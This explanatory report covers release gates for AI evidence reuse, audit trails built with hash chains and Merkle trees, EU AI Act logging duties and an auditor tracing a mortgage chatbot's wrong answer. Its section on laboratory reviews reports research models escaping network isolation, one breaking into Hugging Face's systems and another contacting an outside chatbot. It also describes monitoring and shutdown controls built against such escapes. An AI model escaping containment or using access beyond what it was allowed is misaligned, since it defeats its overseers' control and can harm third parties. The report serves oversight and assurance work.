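Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define when a team can safely reuse a result, and measure how often reuse goes wrong. Their method relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stop matching if anyone edits the record. They accept an old evidence record only if it meets six conditions:

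1. It has a valid signature from someone the policy authorises to sign results for this control.
2. The rules for this control (its dependencies, maximum age and authorised signers) are the same as when the test ran.
3. The intended use, setting and risk tier are the same.
4. The record lists every dependency that the policy names, and the hash of each one matches the version in the new release.
5. The record hasn't expired.
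6. The result was a pass.

The developers must also have prepared the new release under the current policy. The second condition covers only the control's own rules, so changing one control doesn't invalidate the results for the others. But the rules it lists don't include the pass threshold. If the bank raised the threshold from 98% to 99%, an old pass at 98% could still count, so the bank should add the threshold to the list. It would also have to add waivers, because the sixth condition doesn't account for them.

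Mukhopadhyay and Nalla separate the gate from the planner, the program that decides which tests to run again. The planner reruns any control that has a changed dependency or no valid record. If something has changed that no control lists as a dependency, it reruns every control. The gate doesn't use the planner's choices. It determines the required controls from the policy and checks every record. A faulty planner can therefore waste computing time or cause an unnecessary hold, but it can't get a version released without a valid record for every required control.

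Reusing results leads to the same decision as rerunning every test if four things are true. The listed dependencies must include everything that could change a result. The team must be able to tell whether each dependency has changed, usually by comparing hashes. The test must give the same result for the same inputs, or reusing and rerunning must apply the same statistical rule. The gate must also enforce the six conditions.

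The third requirement is hard to meet with language models because their answers vary between runs. A faulty model may pass the Spanish test by chance, and if the bank reuses that result for later releases, it may miss a fault that a new test might have caught.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) takes a stricter approach, requiring an AI agent to collect signed statements from the testing, code review and security scanning services before it can put new software into production. Each statement has an expiry time and applies only to that one request, so the agent can't reuse it. A new statement could still be based on an old test if the testing service signs stored results without checking their dependencies.

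### Nine ways to fool a gate

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared their gate with two weaker ones that resemble common practice. The first trusts the planner and releases a version when every test the planner scheduled has passed. The second looks for a signed pass for each required control and checks that the release names the current policy. It doesn't check who signed each record or which version the record describes. The researchers then gave all three gates nine faulty or manipulated sets of evidence:

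| What is wrong | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks signatures | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data changed, but the planner skipped the fairness test | Releases | Releases | Holds |
| The result comes from a different deployment | Releases | Releases | Holds |
| Someone changed a failed privacy result to a pass | Releases | Holds | Holds |
| The model's developers signed their own robustness result | Releases | Releases | Holds |
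| The result has expired | Holds | Releases | Holds |
| The policy changed before release | Releases | Holds | Holds |
| The team submitted a high-risk system as low-risk | Releases | Releases | Holds |
| Nobody ran a required test | Releases | Holds | Holds |
| The test depends on something the policy doesn't list, and it changed | Releases | Releases | Releases |

Of the nine problems, the first gate stopped one, the second stopped three and the third stopped eight. The one the first gate stopped was an expired result, and it did so only because the planner detected the expiry and reran the test, which failed.

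In the case that passed all three gates, someone changed the definition of the groups of people that a fairness test compared. The policy didn't list that definition as a dependency, so every listed hash still matched and the old result met all six conditions, even though it was based on the old definition. The bank would have the same problem if the assistant took Spanish terms from a shared glossary that nobody had listed.

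The researchers designed both the gate and the nine cases, so the score confirms that the logic works as intended but doesn't measure how well the gate would resist a determined attacker. They also assume that nobody has stolen a signing key and that authorised testers report their results honestly.

On a laptop, the full gate almost always checked nine controls in less than half a millisecond. This is fast enough to check old evidence at every release, and the main problem is making sure that the list of dependencies is complete.

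### How often the list is incomplete

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for running machine-learning work in stages such as data preparation, training and evaluation. Developers declare the inputs to each stage, and DVC reruns a stage only when its definition or a declared input changes. The researchers treated each stage as a control and its output as the evidence.

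They went through 38,083 commits (saved changes) in 714 projects and worked out which stages DVC would rerun for each one. They also traced which code files each stage imports and which settings files it mentions. If one of these files had changed but DVC would have kept the old output, they counted the case as stale reuse.

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but 3.3% of commits had at least one case of stale reuse. These cases occurred in 31% of the projects. Evaluation stages had the highest rate, with about 4.9% of their reused results stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. This is a concern for any release gate, because it relies on the scores that evaluation stages produce.

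The researchers then compared DVC's rule with four alternatives:

| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs avoided | Commits with stale code or settings | The same, including changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use declared inputs (DVC's rule) | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code automatically | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also rerun when the installed software changes | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
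| Use declared inputs, but rerun everything after an undeclared change | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code to the reuse rule removes most of the measured stale reuse and reduces the savings by fewer than two percentage points. But this improvement was almost guaranteed, because the study used the same tracing of imports to decide which results were stale. That tracing misses, for example, files that a program chooses while it runs, and the improved rule would miss them too, so the true rate of stale reuse could be higher than 0.4%.

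The count also includes harmless changes. The researchers checked 40 random cases by hand and found a real undeclared dependency in 36, while the other four were errors in the analysis. In 14 of the 36, the change had plausibly altered the stage's output. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as adding a function that nothing used yet. This suggests that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that had probably become wrong. In one of the 14 cases, developers had rewritten the system prompt of the AI agents they were testing, but DVC would have kept the old scores.

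Rerunning the stages would have given better evidence, but it rarely worked. The researchers selected 40 cases that looked suitable and tried to run each stage twice before the change and once after it. Only three gave usable comparisons, and the output had changed in one of them, a project that predicts which customers will leave. A developer had added 13 items to its list of data to use, but DVC would have kept the old table. In a fourth case, the stage ran before the change and crashed after it. Another four stages gave different outputs when the researchers ran the same code twice. The other 32 wouldn't run properly, often because files or software packages were missing.

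Public projects are also a poor guide to what happens in companies. Many are coursework or personal experiments, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Most commits are never released to anyone. A bank may declare its dependencies more carefully than a student, but it also has more teams, and one team can change a file without knowing that another team's test depends on it. The study shows that the problem exists, but a bank can't use it to estimate how often the problem will occur in its own systems.

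### A county's house valuations

One of the projects was the published pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to produce its initial home valuations. Until August 2024, the pipeline declared each stage's data and settings but not the scripts that the stages ran.

In January 2024, a developer changed one line in the evaluation script so that it stopped estimated values from falling below 1 instead of capping them at 1. The script used these values to calculate statistics on how uniform the county's valuations are and whether the county treats cheap and expensive homes alike. But the script wasn't a declared input, so anyone who ran the pipeline as the documentation recommends would have got the old statistics. A gate that checked only the declared inputs would have accepted those statistics.

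Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024. The maintainers then added each script to its stage's declared inputs, and the researchers found no stale reuse in the next 141 commits. The study shows that an incomplete list of inputs can go unnoticed for months, even in a pipeline that people actively maintain. It doesn't show that the office ever relied on outdated statistics, because staff could have forced a full rerun at any time.

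### Spot checks

A bank can look for missing dependencies by rerunning a random sample of the tests it could have reused. If the bank reruns a share ρ of reused results, and a fault affects *n* releases, the chance that the spot checks miss it every time is

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

If the bank reruns 10% of reused results and a fault affects 20 releases, the chance that no rerun catches it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The bank would probably find the fault eventually, but on average not until the tenth release.

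The formula assumes that rerunning a stale test always reveals the problem. In the manual check, only 35% of the cases involved a change that had plausibly altered the output. If each rerun has a 35% chance of revealing the fault, the chance of missing it 20 times becomes (1 − 0.1 × 0.35)²⁰, or about 49%. A chatbot's scores can also differ by chance, so the bank needs to compare the old and new scores statistically before it treats a difference as a fault.

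How much spot checks help depends on what the bank does after finding a fault. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated 10% spot checks on the 714 projects, assuming that every stale input changed the output. When developers declared only the dependency they had just discovered, the number of commits with stale reuse fell by 22%. When they responded to the first discovery by automatically adding all imported code, it fell by 55%. Automatically adding all imported code from the start reduced it by 87%. If a spot check reveals that the Spanish test depends on an unlisted glossary, the bank should look for missing dependencies in its other tests too.

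### Scores, warnings and blockers

*Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) proposes a gate that can pass a system, issue a warning or block the release. The gate scores each system from 0 to 1 on explainability and on traceability, which is how well someone could reconstruct the origin of an output. High-risk systems need at least 0.70 on both. Some failures, such as leaks of personal data, block the release regardless of the scores. A system that narrowly falls short gets a warning and a list of the smallest improvements that would let it pass. That list could save the developers a round of questions with a reviewer.

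The scores are less convincing. Traceability is the average of five parts, one of which measures whether rerunning the system reproduces its results. A system could score 0 on that part and still meet the high-risk minimum, because scoring 0.9 on each of the other four would give it an average of 0.72.

Muhammad and colleagues also calculate a readiness score to help decide how widely to deploy a system:

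readiness = √(risk × the lower of the two scores)

Suppose two systems score 0.8 on both traceability and explainability. The one with a risk of 0.2 has a readiness of 0.4, which limits it to internal use, while the one with a risk of 0.8 has a readiness of 0.8, so the organisation can deploy it with controls. The riskier system gets the wider release on the same evidence, which seems backwards. A bank could keep the minimum scores and the blockers but leave out the readiness score.

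Muhammad and colleagues tested the gate on synthetic examples and some real models, and describe it as a proof of concept. Their gate makes its decision at release, while Mavračić's policy cards also control individual actions afterwards. The release pipeline can reject a card that is incomplete or inconsistent, but a well-formed card can still contain bad rules. According to Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, neither Audit-as-Code nor similar recent systems define when an old result can be used in place of a new one.

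In their literature review, Nirujan and colleagues describe gates that block an update if a model misses a safety threshold or lacks verifiable records of its origin. Some gates export their results in a standard format that links each check to the legal requirement behind it. The reviewers found that such approaches are still not widely used, so there is little evidence yet on whether they prevent harm.

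### Reviews inside an AI laboratory

A laboratory that builds frontier models needs gates long before public release, because a model can cause harm during testing. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use by staff, and public release.

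OpenAI reviews both a model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves.

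Public release requires further tests, including automated attacks, and outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI also re-examines the alerts its monitoring raised during staff use. An internal safety group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. If the evidence falls short, the company may pause training or withhold the model.

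These reviews depend more on judgement than the bank's gate does. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes the safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. A program could check that a safety case exists and that the right people signed it, but experts would still have to judge whether the argument is sound.

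OpenAI uses a control that fails closed. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and if that system becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops too. This is reasonable for research, where an interruption mostly wastes time and money. If a bank's assistant stopped whenever a monitoring program crashed, customers would notice, so the bank might send their questions to staff instead.

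Old evidence is also a problem for laboratories, because whether an isolated environment can contain a model depends on both the network settings and the model's abilities. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. Even an unchanged environment that contained last year's model may not contain a stronger one. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that it doesn't have to rely on a test of a weaker model.

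## How an audit trail is built and what it proves

Suppose a borrower complains that a bank's AI mortgage assistant recommended an unsuitable loan several months ago. The bank has to find out which version gave the answer, what prompt and settings it used, and who had approved it. By then the test scores may be in one system, the prompt in another and the approval in somebody's email. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a very similar case to argue that an organisation should record all such events in one place as they happen. The proposed design captures the events, stores them so that tampering can be detected, and lets auditors search and check them.

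### Capturing events and decisions

Developers capture technical events by adding small pieces of code, called emitters, to the tools they already use. When someone changes the prompt or a test finishes, the emitter sends a record to the trail. People enter their decisions through a simple form.

| Stage | What the trail records |
|---|---|
| Development | Datasets, training runs, test results, saved copies of the model |
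| Deployment | Releases, rollbacks, and changes to the rollout, prompt, settings, tools or filters |
| Operation | Basic facts about each request and response, blocked answers, signs of drift, incidents |
| Human decisions | Approvals, waivers and attestations |

An approval authorises a step, such as using a dataset or showing the assistant to more customers. In an attestation, a named person vouches for a statement, such as that the bank has a licence for every document in its store. The record of any approval, waiver or attestation includes the decision's owner, reason and scope, any conditions, and links to the supporting documents.

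Developers often have some of this information already. Experiment trackers such as MLflow save the data, code version, settings and scores of each training run. But they are mainly for developers and often omit who approved a change and why. Model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and known limitations, can go out of date. Someone usually compiles them by hand for a particular release, so if the bank edits the prompt three weeks later, the card no longer describes the assistant that customers use.

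The bank also depends on events at its supplier, which may refuse to share its internal logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier instead publish a signed pointer, which gives the location and number of a record in the supplier's log and a few facts that aren't secret, such as the model's version. The bank saves the pointer in its own trail. If a regulator later obtains the supplier's full record, the regulator can check that it matches the pointer.

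The researchers wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the design can work. It can record training runs, log requests to a live system, and prompt staff for the details of an approval or waiver. Developers can add it to a training script with a few lines of code. The researchers didn't test the library in a real organisation, and they leave it to later studies to examine whether auditors would use such a trail and whether it would change how developers behave.

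### What a record contains

Every record has the same core fields, so an auditor can search for all the events that concern one model or one deployment. For the waiver that let the bank release the repayment explanations despite the failed Spanish test, they might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| event_id | 2 |
| timestamp | 3 March 2026, 15:30 UTC |
| system | Mortgage assistant |
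| actor | The approver |
| event_type | Waiver |
| model_id | The supplier's model name and version |
| dataset_id | Spanish test questions, version 4 |
| deployment_id | Website and app |
| details | Reason: translation error. Owner: head of the mortgage team. Limits: Spanish repayment questions go to staff, until 18 March at the latest |
| prev_hash | Hash of the record before |
| curr_hash | Hash of this record |
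| sig (optional) | The approver's digital signature |

The core fields identify the model but not the whole configuration. The bank's last release changed the prompt and documents but kept the same model, so an auditor who searched by model would get records from different releases mixed together. The bank should therefore give each configuration its own identifier and include it in every record.

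An industry can add its own requirements in what Ojewale and colleagues call a profile. For example, a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval before any deployment is completed. A program could then search the trail for deployments that nobody had approved.

### Four linked records

The trail for this release might contain four records, not counting those for the English test and the test of the routing to staff. C7 is the configuration that failed the Spanish test, and C8 is C7 with Spanish repayment questions sent to staff.

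| Record | Event | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation, 2 March | C7 got 96 of 100 Spanish answers right; 98 required; fail | h0 | h1 |
| 2 | Waiver, 3 March | Release allowed if Spanish repayment questions go to staff, until 18 March at the latest | h1 | h2 |
| 3 | Approval, 4 March, 09:05 | Approver authorises C8 for 5% of customers | h2 | h3 |
| 4 | Deployment, 4 March, 11:00 | C8 goes live for 5% of customers | h3 | h4 |

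The software calculates each hash from the record's content and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))
```

Here H is a hash function. The library uses SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. No record comes before the first one, so h0 is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the routing to staff continued until May, and someone hides this by changing "18 March" to "18 June" in the waiver. An auditor who recalculates the hash of record 2 gets a value that doesn't match the stored h2. If the editor replaces h2 with the new value, record 2 passes, but record 3 still contains the old h2. The editor can update that too, but then record 3's new hash doesn't match the stored h3 or the copy of h3 in record 4. To hide the edit, the editor has to recalculate h2, h3 and h4.

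Deleting the waiver would also break the chain, because record 3 would contain a hash that no longer matched the record before it. A function in the library recalculates the whole chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

### Someone who controls the whole log

A computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can edit the waiver, recalculate every later hash and leave a chain with no mismatches.

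Removing the latest records is even easier. Suppose a customer reports a wrong figure and staff add a fifth record, which opens an incident. If someone deletes that record, the other four still form a valid chain. With a hash chain alone, an auditor can detect the deletion only by already knowing from another source what the newest hash should be. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, which is true of a hash chain alone only if the auditor has that hash.

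The simplest solution is to send the newest hash to someone outside the bank. If the bank's external auditor received h4 on 4 March, the auditor could detect any later change to the first four records. The hash is only 64 characters long, and the auditor can't learn anything about customers from it.

Someone could still rewrite records added since the last copy of the hash went out. If the trail has one record for each question and one for each answer, it grows by about 20,000 records a day. A daily copy would leave up to that many exposed, while an hourly copy would reduce that maximum to about 830 on average.

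Some organisations use storage that blocks changes until a set date. This makes tampering harder, but how much harder depends on who can change the storage settings or replace the whole database. *Scaling of End-To-End Governance Risk Assessments for AI Systems*, by Weimer, Gensch and Koller, says its write-only design "guarantees the immutability of the audit trail", but doesn't explain how the design works or report any attempt to break it. All three work for a company that sells AI governance software. A bank should ask a supplier that makes this promise what the supplier's own administrators could change.

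### Signatures and timestamps

If the approver signs the waiver digitally, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator who controls the log but not the approver's private key can't forge a waiver in the approver's name or change a signed one undetected. The protection fails if the administrator also manages the keys, so different people should manage the keys and the log.

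The bank can also sign the newest hash, which prevents someone without the key from presenting a rewritten chain as genuine. However, a signature doesn't always reveal missing records. An administrator could restore Monday's log together with Monday's signed hash, and the two would match. The auditor would notice only if they knew a newer signed hash should exist, for example because the bank has to send one every hour.

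A trusted timestamp guards against backdating. The time in each record comes from the bank's own clock, which an administrator can change. To get independent evidence, the bank sends a hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. The service never receives the record itself. If the approver forgot the waiver and wrote it on 10 March, the bank couldn't get a timestamp for 3 March.

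The timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time, but someone may have written it much earlier. If someone steals a signing key, the bank can still rely on signatures timestamped before the theft, but it has to treat later ones as doubtful.

### Proving that one record belongs to a large log

A hash chain is inconvenient when an auditor wants to check only one record. To link the waiver to the newest hash, the auditor needs every record after it. At 20,000 records a day, the log reaches a million records in 50 days. If each record takes up one kilobyte, the auditor has to process about a gigabyte, including records about customers unrelated to the waiver.

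A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. For four records, the calculation is:

```
a = H(record 1)     b = H(record 2)
c = H(record 3)     d = H(record 4)

left  = H(a, b)
right = H(c, d)
root  = H(left, right)
```

To prove that the waiver, record 2, is in the tree, the bank supplies the waiver and two hashes, *a* and *right*. The auditor calculates *b* from the waiver, then *left* from *a* and *b*, then the root from *left* and *right*. If this root matches one that the bank published earlier, the waiver was in the log at that time and nobody has changed it since.

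Each time the number of records doubles, the proof needs one more hash. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, a proof for a million records needs about 20 hashes. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order, with new ones added at the end.

This also lets the bank share part of the trail. Ojewale and colleagues propose exporting selected records with their hashes for regulators. If the bank exported only the waivers from a simple chain, the regulator could check each waiver against its hash, but couldn't link them together without the records in between. With a Merkle tree, the bank can prove that each waiver belongs to the log without handing over any conversations. The regulator still has to trust the bank, or search the full log, to know it has received all the waivers.

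### Public transparency logs

A bank could still show one root to its auditor and another to its regulator. Public transparency logs make this harder by publishing the root where anyone can see it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lists the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Site owners can now search public logs for certificates they didn't request, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari require certificates to appear in them.

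The log's operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, so several independent organisations need to compare the roots they have seen. The bank should publish only roots, because nobody can reliably withdraw information from a public log once others have copied it.

For an ordinary mortgage assistant, sending a signed hash to the external auditor every hour is probably enough. Public logs make more sense when many organisations rely on the same records and don't trust one another, such as when hundreds of banks rent a model from one supplier.

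### What tamper evidence can't show

All these methods protect a record only after it enters the log. If a faulty grader counts 98 correct Spanish answers instead of 96, the chain will preserve the wrong number, just as it would preserve a fabricated result.

Hashes and signatures also cannot show that every event entered the log. If an employee changes the prompt through an old administration page that doesn't send events to the log, the change won't appear in the trail and the chain stays valid. The bank can look for such gaps by comparing the trail with other sources. For example, if the web server counted 10,000 questions in a day and the trail contains 9,940, then 60 are missing. A program can also hash the live prompt every hour and compare the result with the hash in the latest deployment record. These checks work best when different people run the systems being compared.

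Even a true and complete trail doesn't explain why something went wrong. In an example from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft visit notes, and staff discover that some patients got follow-up care late. The trail might show that someone changed the note template shortly before the delays began. The hospital would still have to review patients' charts to find out whether the new template caused the delays, since doctors may have missed the same follow-ups before the change.

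### Personal data and deletion

A log that nobody can edit without detection is a bad place for personal data. Customers may tell the assistant about a divorce, an illness or missed payments. EU data protection law requires the bank to limit how long it keeps such information and gives customers a right to have it erased in some cases. But deleting a record from the chain causes the same mismatch as tampering.

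The usual solution is to keep the conversation in a separate store and put only its hash in the trail. The bank can then delete the text without breaking the chain. Ojewale and colleagues similarly recommend putting hashes and redacted summaries in the trail and setting stricter access rules for the full logs. Their library records a hash of each request and response and can add a short preview of the text.

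A plain hash doesn't always hide the content. If a message consists only of an eight-digit account number, there are 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a minute. The bank should add a long random value to each message before hashing it, store that value with the message, and delete both together. The remaining hash can't then be used to guess the text. A lawyer may still have to decide whether the rest of the record, such as its time and session number, identifies a customer.

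Once the bank has deleted the text, it can't check what the assistant told that customer. This matters for mortgages because the harm can appear late. The borrower who followed the assistant's advice and moved house after fourteen months would complain long after a six-month log had been deleted. If the assistant discusses five-year fixed rates, the bank has a reason to keep those conversations for more than five years, and should record that reason. It has less reason to keep questions about branch opening hours for that long.

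### Access and cost

Access to the trail should depend on what it contains. An auditor who checks waivers doesn't need to see customers' conversations, and developers who add records shouldn't be able to change old ones. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording each time someone exports data from the trail, and they warn against using the trail to monitor workers. Approvals have to identify the approver, but a manager could misuse these records to rank reviewers by speed, which would encourage reviewers to approve proposals without reading the evidence.

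Storage is cheap for a system of this size. At one kilobyte per record, 20,000 records a day come to about 7 gigabytes a year. Saving the full text of each conversation and the passages the assistant found, at 30 kilobytes per question, would add about 110 gigabytes a year to the bank's storage. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing those 110 gigabytes for a year would cost about $26.

Staff time costs more. Recording 100 decisions a month at ten minutes each takes managers almost 17 hours. Someone also has to manage the signing keys, investigate mismatches and answer requests from customers who want their data. When a system produces millions of records, auditors need software to summarise them and pick out possible violations. A software fault can make an emitter miss a prompt change, so the bank should test its emitters just as it tests the assistant.

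### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, so the requirement would probably apply to the mortgage assistant only if it started to assess whether customers can get a loan. Amendments in July 2026 left the wording of the logging and record-keeping duties unchanged but postponed them, along with the other high-risk duties, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

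*Article 12*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support the provider's monitoring after release and the deployer's monitoring of daily use. The article specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

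Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or approvals. A system could therefore produce logs that satisfy its wording but are easy to alter, or that omit who authorised a release. Some of the missing information belongs in the technical documentation and quality-management records that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires providers to keep. The retention periods differ considerably:

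| Article | Who must keep what | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider: technical documentation, quality-management documents and declaration of conformity | Until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider: automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer: automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

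Both *Article 19*, in activeMind.legal's copy, and the European Commission's *Article 26* allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to change the six-month minimum. Banks and other financial institutions with their own governance rules must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires, so their compliance staff have to check the retention period in those rules too. The words "under its control" also matter to a bank that rents a model, because the supplier may hold the only logs of what happened on the model's servers. The bank needs a contract that gives it access to those logs.

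The amendments also let the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies it directly supervises to keep any data and documents it considers necessary. An automatic deletion programme therefore needs a way to exempt selected records. The Commission may limit logging and other duties for some AI in regulated products where existing product law gives at least equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

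### The logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into detailed requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities and an information model for AI logs. A European standard, EN 18229-1, will build on it and connect it to the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this arrangement avoids developing the same technical material twice, and that the European standard's link to the law lets a company presume it complies.

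In June 2026, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one was open for comment from national standards bodies. In September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, labels it ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the standards bodies expected to publish it in 2026.

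The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers choosing which events to log, regularly reviewing that choice, storing and retaining logs, protecting them, and privacy. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. The bank would need to log both, because if complaints rise after the assistant opens to first-time buyers, a log of software changes alone might not show why.

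iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page lists 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard, less than six months before the first logging duties begin. A bank that waits for that edition may have to choose its record fields, add emitters to every tool and test them in that time. The bank could instead start now with the core fields and keep the details flexible, since adding a field later is much easier than reconstructing events that nobody recorded.

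## How auditors use stored results

An auditor investigating a complaint has to start from one answer and work back to the decision that allowed it. Suppose a borrower complains to the mortgage bank in September 2026. In March, the assistant told the borrower that repaying the loan early would cost 1% of the balance, but when the borrower sold the house, the bank charged 3%. The bank's internal audit department assigns the case to someone who had no part in releasing the assistant.

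### Tracing one wrong answer

The borrower remembers only that the conversation took place in early March, so the auditor first has to find the exact date. The auditor searches by the borrower's login and finds a conversation at 23:40 UTC on 9 March. The borrower's screenshot shows 00:40 on 10 March because the phone displays local time. If the bank had changed the assistant around midnight, an auditor who relied on the screenshot could have examined the wrong version.

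On 4 March the bank had released configuration C8 to 5% of customers and left everyone else on the old one, so the date alone doesn't identify the version. The record of the answer includes the configuration's identifier, C8, which shows that the borrower used the new version. Without the identifier, an auditor would have estimated a 95% chance that the borrower had used the old one.

The auditor then searches the audit trail for everything linked to C8. The trail contains the failed Spanish test and the waiver, under which Spanish questions about repayment charges were supposed to go to staff. The borrower had written in Spanish but used the English words "early repayment charge". The assistant answered from the mistranslated document instead of sending the question to staff.

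Before relying on these records, the auditor checks them against the hashes that the bank had sent to its external auditor.

The auditor next reruns some of the tests. The supplier has withdrawn the old model, so the auditor can't repeat the whole conversation, but the program that routes questions to staff belongs to the bank and still works. The developers had tested it on 50 questions written entirely in Spanish, and it sent all of them to staff. The auditor reruns 20 of them and gets the same result, so the stored score looks genuine. The auditor then writes 60 new questions that mix the two languages, and the program fails to send 21 of them to staff.

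The auditor still doesn't know how many customers were affected. During the two-week waiver, customers on C8 asked roughly 420 questions about repayment charges. Reading them all at a minute each takes about seven hours and is better than estimating. The auditor finds that nine mixed-language questions had reached the assistant and that four customers had got the wrong charge.

The trail shows that the approver authorised C8, but not what the approver had read or understood. In the interview, the auditor asks for an account of the decision before showing any documents, because people may adjust their memories to match a record they are shown. The approver recalls the developers saying that the routing caught all Spanish questions, and the developers separately give the same account. Both could be misremembering after six months, so the auditor looks for the message and finds it attached to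 the approval.

The finding might read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The waiver required Spanish repayment questions to go to staff |
| What happened | The assistant answered nine such questions, four of them wrongly |
| Cause | The routing test had no questions that mixed languages |
| Effect | Four customers got a figure that was too low, and one sold a house |
| Action | The head of the mortgage team contacts the other three customers and adds mixed-language questions to the test by 31 October |

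The auditor adds that the approver had the authority to sign the waiver and that the records matched the hashes held outside the bank. Legal staff decide whether the bank owes the borrower compensation.

### What inspection, reruns and new tests can establish

Inspecting records is the best way to find out what people knew and decided at the time. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of its internal teams, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees. Reviewers who work this way can find gaps and contradictions in a company's reasoning, but they depend on the company to hand over the right documents.

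Auditors can rerun a test to check whether a stored score is real. A rerun can expose a score that was invented or that belongs to another version of the system. It won't reveal a badly designed test, because a wrong answer key distorts both scores in the same way. A small gap between the stored score and the new one is weak evidence of a problem, since a chatbot's answers vary between runs.

Only a new test can reveal a failure that the old ones didn't cover, but it requires access to a working system and someone who knows what to look for. Its results are also a poor basis for blaming people. The auditor's 60 questions show that the routing was faulty, but the approver didn't have those results in March. Whether the approver should have asked about mixed-language questions is a separate judgement.

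### Who the auditor works for

Auditors differ in how much they can see and in how free they are to report it:

| | Internal audit | Certification | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Employees outside the team that built the system | A certification company that the bank hires | Researchers or a specialist firm |
| Usual access | Most records, staff and systems | The documents, interviews and samples needed to check a standard | Whatever the agreement allows, from the public product to unreleased models |
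| Usual result | A report to senior managers and the board | A certificate for a named standard and scope | Findings that the evaluator may be able to publish |
| Main weakness | The auditors' employer is the organisation they audit | The client pays and can choose another certifier | The company can limit access |

What a certificate covers depends on its scope. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the bank manages its AI work, and the bank could hold one while the assistant misquotes repayment charges. A product certificate would cover the assistant itself. Kuch and Kirmes argue in *AI Certification* that existing international standards already provide most of the procedures for certifying AI products, but that the testing tools are still in development. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the certifiers. If they are right, a certifier could follow a sound procedure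 and still lack a good test of whether a chatbot steers borrowers towards a product.

European law often does not require an outside body to assess an AI system. If the mortgage assistant started to assess creditworthiness, the AI Act would let its own provider carry out the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. The provider's records would then be the main evidence that it had done the assessment properly.

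### Auditing every day

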